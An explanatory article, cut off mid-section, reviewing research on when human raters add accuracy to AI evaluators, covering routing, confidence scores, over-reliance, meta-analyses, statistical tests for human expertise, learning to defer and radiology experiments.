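# Finding the cases where human judges still outperform AI evaluators

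## What it means for human judgement to add value on some cases

An AI evaluator is a computer program, now usually a large language model, that judges, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a chatbot's answer is true. A human rater is a person who makes the same judgement. To find out how good either is, researchers compare the judgements with a reference answer, which they have decided to treat as correct. This answer may come from a later biopsy for a scan or from what happened for a forecast, but for many other tasks it can come only from a panel of experts.

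A test comparing AI and human judges usually produces an average accuracy for each. If the AI is right on 85% of cases and people are right on 75%, the AI is the better choice when one judge must handle every case. But the averages don't show whether people are right on any of the cases the AI gets wrong. If every AI mistake is also a human mistake, replacing AI answers with human ones can't improve accuracy and may lower it. If people get some of those cases right, and someone can tell beforehand roughly which ones, human review of those cases makes the whole system more accurate. Researchers call it complementarity when a combination of human and AI judgements is more accurate than either alone.

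### Four outcomes on a thousand cases

Suppose both judges answer the same 1,000 cases. Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 680 | 70 (opportunity) | 750 |
| **Human wrong** | 170 (risk of deferral) | 80 | 250 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The opportunity is the 70 cases (7% of the total) that only the human gets right. The risk of deferral is the 170 cases (17%) that only the AI gets right, because handing those to a person turns a right answer into a wrong one. These definitions follow *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which reports an opportunity of 12.7% on safety-related questions.

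A router is a rule or model that decides for each case whether the human or the AI answer counts. An oracle router is an imaginary one that picks a right answer whenever either judge has one. It fails only on the 80 cases that both get wrong, so it scores 92%. There are two ways to reach that number:

- AI accuracy plus opportunity: 85% + 7% = 92%
- human accuracy plus risk of deferral: 75% + 17% = 92%

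The oracle therefore gains 7 points over the AI and 17 over the human. The gain that matters is the one over the better judge. This is always the smaller of opportunity and risk, because the better judge has fewer mistakes for the other to correct. The opportunity also cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so if the AI is right on 97% of cases, people can add at most 3 points.

With the AI at 85% accuracy and people at 75%, the opportunity (the share of cases the AI gets wrong and people get right) could be anywhere from zero to 15%. If the two made their mistakes independently, it would be about 11%. Here it is 7%, because some cases are hard for both. People are right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right, but on only 47% of the cases it gets wrong.

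An opportunity of 7% could also arise by chance alone. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's 150 errors, giving an opportunity of 7.5% and an oracle score of 92.5%. The oracle's score is an upper limit, and part of it may be luck that no real router could use.

Faulty reference answers can also distort the count. If the reference is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the human makes the same mistake on some of them while the AI does not, those cases are counted in the opportunity cell even though the AI was right. Shi and colleagues sensibly accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, but an error rate near 10% would still be larger than the whole opportunity in the example.

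### Why hindsight is not a niche

A router needs a niche, which is a class of cases that can be recognised before the right answer is known and on which human judges are right more often than the AI. "Posts written in a regional dialect" could be a niche, but "posts the AI misjudged" could not, because identifying them requires the right answer. Likewise, a list of the 70 cases on which the human was right and the AI wrong, compiled from the results, is of no use for routing the next thousand cases.

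Suppose a rule sends 100 of the 1,000 cases to people. In 40 of them only the human is right, and in 30 only the AI is right. In the other 30, both are right or both are wrong, so it makes no difference who decides. The rule therefore corrects 40 answers and spoils 30. This net gain of 10 raises the system's accuracy from 85% to 86% and requires 100 human judgements. Reporting that the rule "finds 57% of the human corrections" would be accurate but quite misleading, because that figure leaves out the 30 answers the rule spoils.

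In general, the net gain equals the number of cases sent to people multiplied by the difference between human and AI accuracy on those cases. This is why deferring to the human whenever the two disagree fails. Exactly one judge is right on 240 of the 1,000 cases, and the human is that judge on only 70 of them, or 29%. Siding with the human every time only matches the human's own accuracy of 75%. A useful rule has to select cases where, when only one judge is right, it is the human more than half the time.

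The split of 40 to 30 could also be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 70 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. A researcher who tries several rules on one set of data will probably find one that looks this good by chance, so the rule has to be tested on fresh cases. Statisticians have developed methods for building such rules, including learning to defer, which trains a system to decide when to answer and when to pass a case to a person.

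### Confidence scores

An obvious candidate rule is to sort cases by the AI's own confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes this as a gate. Each answer comes with a score between 0 and 1. The system acts on answers above a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer.

Two properties of the score matter, calibration and discrimination, and a score can easily have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a score is well calibrated, about 60% of answers scored 0.6 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly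 chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the AI in the example attaches a confidence of 0.85 to every one of its 1,000 answers. It is right on 85% of them, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for routing. A threshold of 0.80 sends people no cases, a threshold of 0.90 sends them all 1,000, and the AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6. Now suppose the AI gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one. These scores are badly calibrated, since answers with a score of 0.97 are never correct. But a threshold of 0.98 sends people exactly the 150 errors, they get 70 of them right, and the system reaches the oracle's 92%.

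Anyone with past results can easily repair the second score by relabelling 0.97 as 0 and 0.99 as 1. This kind of repair can't help the first score because, as Alves and Vermeersch note, rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change discrimination.

Their own experiment shows the same split in a real model. They asked a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to answer questions, mostly on reading comprehension, and state its confidence. The stated confidence was off by only 0.07 on average, yet it separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. The model gave only eight different confidence values across 10,705 answers. A threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, against 80% of all answers. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal state was much worse calibrated,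 with an average error of 0.22, but its AUROC was about 0.88, which makes it better for choosing cases. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so these numbers will not carry over to them.

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC values, which measure how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, from 2024 and 2025 studies of models such as GPT-4 answering factual questions. Most values were between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and withholds doubtful answers to reduce that rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers along with the wrong ones. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28% of them, and the share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. In a system with human review, those withheld right answers go to people, who will get some of them wrong.

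Even excellent discrimination shows only where the AI is most likely to be wrong, not whether people do better on those cases. If the AI is right on 55% of its least confident cases and people are right on 50% of them, sending those cases to people lowers accuracy on them by 5 percentage points. A router therefore also needs an estimate of human accuracy. Calibration becomes useful again here, because the comparison makes sense only if a score of 0.55 means the AI is right 55% of the time.

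### Over-reliance

A router keeps the human and AI judgements separate. In many real arrangements, a person instead sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, in the hope that they will act as the router. But the person may over-rely on the AI, accepting wrong advice when they would have done better alone. Researchers can detect this by recording the person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as cases where the person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. The opposite failure, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance.

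Over-reliance reduces the number of AI errors that people correct. If people who see the AI's answer adopt it on 50 of the 70 cases they would have got right alone, they correct only 20. Overall accuracy may hide this loss completely. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they had programmed to be either right or confidently wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects held for an AI that is right 85% of the time, people's accuracy would be about 19 points higher on average with the AI, but 15 points lower on the cases where it was wrong and needed correcting.

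*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers picked questions on which the AI's advice would almost always be wrong. In one experiment with 812 participants and no money at stake, people were right 28% of the time without AI and 10% with it, while their average stated confidence rose from 30 to 76. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised accuracy somewhat, to 33% without AI and 17% with it. Because of how the questions were picked, the experiments show what people do when the AI is wrong, not whether they are better off with AI in general.

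Showing people more of an AI's working may not help them catch its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, and others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Seeing them agree made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and seeing them disagree had no effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often people follow an AI from how well they can tell when it is right. Only an improvement in people's ability to tell when the AI is right preserves their corrections.

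People do not always defer too much, though. In the question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of the chances to accept correct advice. Over-reliance rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of such experiments. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well the human did alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

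Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination outperformed both when humans alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than humans (g = −0.54).

In one earlier study, adding human judgement to an AI's lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The two tasks had the same design, and the AI alone scored 73% on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

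These results are dated in one respect, because the experiments ended in mid-2023 and most of the AI systems in them were not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, human-AI combinations beat humans alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

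The encouraging result from 2024 did not clearly reappear in the newer data. On tasks where the human is better than the AI, a human-AI combination has to beat the human alone to beat the better of the two, and in the newer data combinations did not do so by a wide margin.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the original experiments gave people little chance to do well. They found that only 10 of the same 74 studies told participants whether their answers were right, and without that feedback it is hard to learn when to trust an AI. In studies with feedback, people and AI together did somewhat better relative to the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but the uncertainty on both figures is wide. The objection seems fair, but it still needs an experimental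 test because none of the studies deliberately varied feedback.

For finding niches, the more important gap in this evidence is that few experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each beforehand, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 synthesis found better results where humans and AI divided the work, though this is again a correlation. The negative averages therefore mostly describe people who saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves when to rely on it, and they combine every case in a task. In almost any of those experiments, people could have done better on some class of cases without this appearing in the average.

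## Statistical methods for finding where people outperform a model

To establish a niche where people outperform an AI, researchers need data showing that people know something about its cases that the AI's answers don't already reflect, and that people are right more often on those cases. Statisticians have good tests for this extra knowledge, but the tests can be positive even where people are less accurate than the AI.

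### Swapping judgements between look-alike cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for extra knowledge by swapping an expert's judgements. Suppose two patients have identical recorded data, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the recorded data, the choice between the two is arbitrary, and swapping the decisions is as likely to help as to hurt. If the doctor noticed something real, swapping will usually make things worse. The test has four steps:

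1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are the same, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two judgements.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the coin tosses many times (1,000 in this study).
4. Work out how often a swapped dataset has as few errors as the original. If this almost never happens, the expert was using information outside the recorded data.

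The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool, rates their risk from 0 to 23 using nine patient characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within 30 days.

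The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Yet the swap test found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions drew on information missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the decisions could change the number of errors only if the doctors had admitted just one of the two patients and just one needed admission. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it. Doctors can ask, for instance, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

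The doctors' low accuracy partly reflects caution. They missed only 1% of the patients who needed admission, while the rule with a threshold of 7 would have missed 27%. But a cautious rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have missed 2% and been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors, even though the doctors had extra information. The test also doesn't identify the patients for whom a hospital should prefer the doctor's decision. It only rules out models that use the same nine characteristics. A model given the full medical notes might also be able to use the information about blood thinners.

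The test needs some adjustment for AI evaluators, because no two scans or chat transcripts are identical. Pairing similar cases raises the risk of a false positive, since the expert may be reacting to a small difference that a model could also detect. Alur and colleagues suggest matching cases on the model's own prediction instead. For example, a researcher could pair transcripts that an AI judge gave the same verdict with the same confidence, then swap the human verdicts within each pair. A positive result would show that people add information to that particular judge's output.

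### Groups of cases that models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace pairs with larger groups. They call a group indistinguishable for a class of models if, within the group, every model's predictions have almost no covariance with the truth. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes the cases in such a group as "effectively" identical for prediction, even if they look different to a person.

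Inside such a group, no model in the class can do much better than giving every case the same probability. If human judgements vary with the truth there, a simple regression on those judgements has a lower squared error than any of the models. The difference is at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and truth, less a small allowance because the models may still be able to distinguish the cases slightly. The factor is four because a judgement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most a quarter.

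They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the reference answer, and three other radiologists were the human judges. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. All eight algorithms answered "positive" for 148 of the patients (29.6%), which makes that group easy to recognise in advance.

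Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a rescaled covariance between answers and truth, which is 0 for any judge who gives every case the same answer. Each algorithm did so here, so it scores 0 however often it is right. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, which makes it possible to count how many of the algorithms' errors each radiologist's "negative" answers would have corrected and how many correct answers they would have overturned.

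| | Algorithm errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy on the 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight algorithms** | – | – | 72% |
| **Radiologist 1** | 18 | 17 | 72% |
| **Radiologist 2** | 20 | 29 | 66% |
| **Radiologist 3** | 8 | 7 | 72% |

Giving the whole group to radiologist 1 or 3 would gain one right answer, and giving it to radiologist 2 would lose nine. So people add information about this group, but the group isn't clearly a niche. When radiologist 1 answered "negative", the patient was healthy 51% of the time, compared with 21% when the answer was "positive". A hospital that worries a lot about false alarms might reasonably order another test for the patients radiologist 1 called negative.

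The researchers found similar patterns for two of the four other conditions they studied, and had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. A model built from 33 features of each photograph was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of human judges. The human guesses still helped predict success within every set of photographs that the model scored alike.

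### Learning to defer

The methods above take the AI as given, but learning to defer can also change the AI by training it together with the router. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed this approach from rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. That penalty doesn't depend on how capable the person who gets the case is. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse.

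Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as one joint loss. For a case x with right answer y, the human answers m and the AI answers h(x). The router r(x) is 0 if the AI's answer counts and 1 if the human's does. The loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The loss is therefore the error rate of the whole system. The best possible router defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right, given x. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows a fixed penalty each time the system consults the human, which makes deferral rarer.

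This loss is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps each time an answer changes from wrong to right. Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer and rewards it on training cases the human got right. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), training with early substitutes of this kind is not guaranteed to find an AI and router that together make no errors, even when the models under consideration include such a pair.

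The joint loss matters because the best AI for a team can perform badly on its own. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the human is right on 95% of A but 60% of B. A small model can't learn both groups well, so its designers have to choose which one it should learn well.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Model alone | Human takes A, model takes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
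| **General model** | 85% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| **Specialised model** | 50% | 95% | 68% | 95% |

Anyone choosing by standalone accuracy would pick the general model and get a team that is 8 points worse. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a similar situation 200 times with simple linear models and found that training the AI and the router together beat training them separately by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1).

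The benefit was smaller for more capable models. On a standard image-recognition task, joint training raised accuracy from 62% to 70% with only 2,000 training images, but by about 1 point with the full set of 50,000. On detecting hateful and offensive tweets, the gain was about half a point. The human experts in these experiments were mostly simulated. Madras and colleagues used a second neural network with access to extra data, and Mozannar and Sontag mostly used programs that were reliable on some categories and guessed on others. Real people's strengths are probably less tidy, which would make them harder for a router to learn.

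Most people who use a large language model as an evaluator can't retrain it, so the router is the only part they can train. CoDoC, the medical system described in the radiology section, takes this approach, as do the routers for language models discussed later.

### Measuring the information people add

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure what human judgements add to an AI's, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. The measure assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available judgements relate to the truth. The value people add is the best average score this decision-maker can reach with both the human and the AI judgements, minus the best average score with the AI's alone. Researchers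 estimate it by training one predictor on the AI's judgements and another on both the AI's and the human's, then comparing the two on cases left out of training.

The 148 X-rays make a convenient example. Knowing only that all eight algorithms answered "positive", an ideal forecaster would give every patient a 72% chance of having the condition, for an average squared error of 0.203. Adding radiologist 1's answers changes the forecast to 79% after a "positive" and 49% after a "negative", and the error falls to 0.187. That is an improvement of about 8%, though only one more final answer would be right. (These figures use the same patients for fitting and scoring, so they are slightly too favourable.)

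This measure does not show who is more accurate. A person who is always wrong on yes-or-no questions provides as much information as one who is always right, because the ideal decision-maker can reverse the answers. A large value is therefore a good reason to look for a niche, but a router that simply hands cases to people may benefit little from that information.

In the 2025 work, Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays and five image models, using blood tests for heart problems as the reference answer. Radiologists' written reports contained information that every model's predictions lacked, and vice versa. This is better evidence than the atelectasis result in one respect, because the reference answer didn't come from other radiologists. Guo and colleagues also studied deepfake videos. The predictions of an AI with 65% accuracy contained about 65% of the available information,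 while human judgements contained about 15%. That rose to only about 30% for people who had seen the AI's prediction, so they failed to use much of the information it gave them. But knowing whether a video showed a person with dark skin added more information to the AI's predictions than to the human judgements, which suggests that people were already making more use of this feature than the AI was.

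A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily make human judgements more or less useful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that when a model improves at something people already knew, they have less to add than before. If it improves at something they never knew, their contribution may survive. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to measure what people add again for each new model. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses such a measure as a training objective, so that a language model learns to describe useful signals in a text that existing decisions have missed.

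### How many cases it takes to establish a niche

Once researchers have a candidate class, they need to check that people really are right more often than the model there. The usual method is McNemar's test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the test uses only the cases where exactly one judge is right and determines whether their split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce.

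Suppose that in some class only the human is right on 25% of cases and only the AI on 15%, so people are 10 points more accurate. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. A formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of cases both must judge:

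N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.15 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 306

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Of the 306 cases, about 122 will have exactly one judge right, split roughly 77 to 46 in the human's favour. Researchers need many more cases to detect a smaller advantage, about 1,950 if only the human is right in 22% of cases and only the model in 18%. They need fewer when the two judges rarely differ, about 102 if those shares are 12% and 2%.

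Researchers can't easily predict how often exactly one judge will be right. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, propose counting such cases partway through a study, without looking at which judge is ahead, and then adjusting the sample size. They prove that this doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. The method is particularly cheap for yes-or-no questions, where exactly one judge is right whenever the two disagree. Researchers can therefore count disagreements before paying for any reference answers, and then buy them only for the 122 or so disputed cases.

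All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If many come from the same patient or concern the same document, each one adds less evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Offsetting an error three times as large takes about nine times as many cases.

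### Testing twenty candidate classes

Researchers rarely test just one class of cases where people might outperform the AI. They might divide the cases by topic, language, length and the AI's confidence, and easily end up with twenty classes. If people and the AI are equally accurate in all twenty, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one class will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Half of these false positives favour the AI, but the chance of getting at least one that favours people is still 40%.

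The share of discoveries that are false depends on how many real niches there are and how much data each class has. Suppose two of the twenty are real, with the 25% and 15% shares above, and in the other eighteen people and the AI are equally accurate. With 306 cases per class, the researchers will on average find 1.6 real niches and 0.45 false ones, so about a fifth of their discoveries are false. With only 60 cases per class, the power falls to about 24%, and they will find about 0.47 real niches and still 0.45 false ones, so roughly half of their discoveries are false. They will also overestimate the human advantage in the real niches they find, because with 60 cases the measured advantage has to be around 16 points to reach significance, when the true one is 10.

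The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty classes, each test has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the required number of cases per class from 306 to 583, or 11,660 human judgements in total. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries instead of the chance of making any. It takes fewer human judgements to explore all twenty classes with existing data, choose the most promising one, and test only that one on 306 fresh cases.

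### Missing outcomes and unreliable reference answers

More cases won't help if the outcomes are misleading. In many settings, people see the outcome only for cases on which someone acted. If moderators review only posts that an AI has flagged, nobody finds out which harmful posts it missed, and the data will never show a niche among those posts where people outperform the AI. The obvious remedy is to have both people and the AI judge a random sample of all cases, selected regardless of the AI's verdict.

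The bleeding study had a version of this problem. Patients in hospital can get urgent treatment more easily, and the study counted urgent treatment as proof that the admission was right, so admitting a patient could have made that decision look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that this risk is greatly reduced because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. I would not add a caveat to the 42-to-2 split for this reason alone, but the same test would be much less convincing where one person decides on both admission and treatment.

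Errors in the reference answers can also hide a human niche or create a false one. If the reference is wrong at random on 10% of yes-or-no cases, a true split of 25% to 15% looks like 24% to 16%, and the number of cases needed rises from 306 to about 482. Mistakes shared by the reference and the human judge can even reverse the result. Suppose only the human is right on 18 of 100 cases and only the AI on 22. If the reference repeats the human's mistake on five of those 22, the count becomes 23 to 17, and the class looks like a human niche. The atelectasis study could have this problem, since radiologists supplied both the judgements and the reference answers. Where no independent outcome exists, a new panel can at least re-examine the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the AI.

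## Radiology: chest X-rays and breast screening

Radiology is a good field in which to look for cases where humans still outperform AI, because hospitals keep large archives of scans and researchers can give the same scans to radiologists and to an AI. This direct comparison shows who was right on which cases, while a trial of a whole workflow, such as AI-supported breast screening, shows only whether the workflow found more disease.

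### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Both CheXpert and the radiologists gave probabilities for abnormalities, and the radiologists also said whether each patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

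Each radiologist worked under different conditions, sometimes seeing only the X-ray and sometimes also the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Most radiologists assessed each patient once. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. These two groups let the researchers compare the same person's judgement of the same X-ray with and without AI.

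Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference answers. They also saw the clinical history, and an abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. This is a reasonable choice because most chest conditions have no definitive test, but the specialists could make the same mistakes as the radiologists they were compared with. The findings held under several other versions of the reference answers, all also based on radiologists' opinions.

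The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction raised the AUROC to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI's output lacked, as in the X-ray study of cases that algorithms could not tell apart.

Clinical history was one source of this knowledge, and it brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the reference answers on average. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. This advantage may not last, because a newer model that receives clinical histories could use them too. Agarwal and colleagues explain that AI developers lacked these histories mainly because of privacy rules and the work of preparing the records.

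### Why seeing the AI's predictions did not help

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average, even though their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they multiplied the odds of an abnormality by only about 1.4 when the prediction on its own should have led them to multiply the odds by four. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though the AI had analysed the same X-ray.

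The second mistake can lead radiologists to raise an estimate they should lower. Suppose 15% of patients have some abnormality, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI then gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is a warning, because it is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist's 60% already accounts for the shadow. If the AI usually gives a higher probability when such a shadow is a real abnormality, 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although using the information correctly would have lowered them.

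The benefit and harm of showing radiologists the AI's predictions nearly cancelled out. In the quarter of readings where the researchers' theory predicted a benefit, the AI's prediction moved radiologists' probabilities closer to the reference answer by an average of 0.095. In the other three quarters, it moved them further away by 0.03 to 0.04.

Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist. They calculated the cheapest policy for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, using the AI's probability to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient, and they inferred from the radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed abnormality. Under the cheapest policy, the AI decides almost every case if a missed abnormality costs less than $100.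 If it costs far more, radiologists are involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

The policy sends cases to radiologists when the AI's probability is neither high nor low. Radiologists seem to outperform the AI on these cases, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated this from the experiment's data and did not test the policy on new patients. They also had too few patients with AI probabilities above 80% to tell whether radiologists or the AI do better on those cases.

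### Experience did not predict who benefits

A hospital might instead hope to show AI predictions only to the radiologists who will use them well. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists, using data on 15 diagnostic tasks from 140 participants in the same experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, average error rose by up to 1.3 points for some radiologists when they saw the AI's predictions and fell by up to 1.4 for others. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

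Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would improve with AI. Many people assume that weaker radiologists gain the most, but when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was not significant. A simple analysis of the data does show a relationship, with each extra point of error without AI associated with about 0.36 points more benefit. That pattern comes from chance, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will usually do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help.

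The AI's accuracy did matter, as larger AI errors made radiologists perform worse overall and on half of the individual diagnoses. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI advice. Apart from how much they benefited from advice, radiologists differed greatly in accuracy, and the 22% who outperformed CheXpert would be better choices for the cases a hospital assigns to people.

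### A later test with language models

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the same question in fact-checking, where they could test a policy on new judgements. Untrained participants decided whether statements were true or false after seeing probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers first measured how often people were right at each level of AI probability. They then worked out the best policy, which lets the AI decide when its probability is near 0 or 1 and sends the other cases to people.

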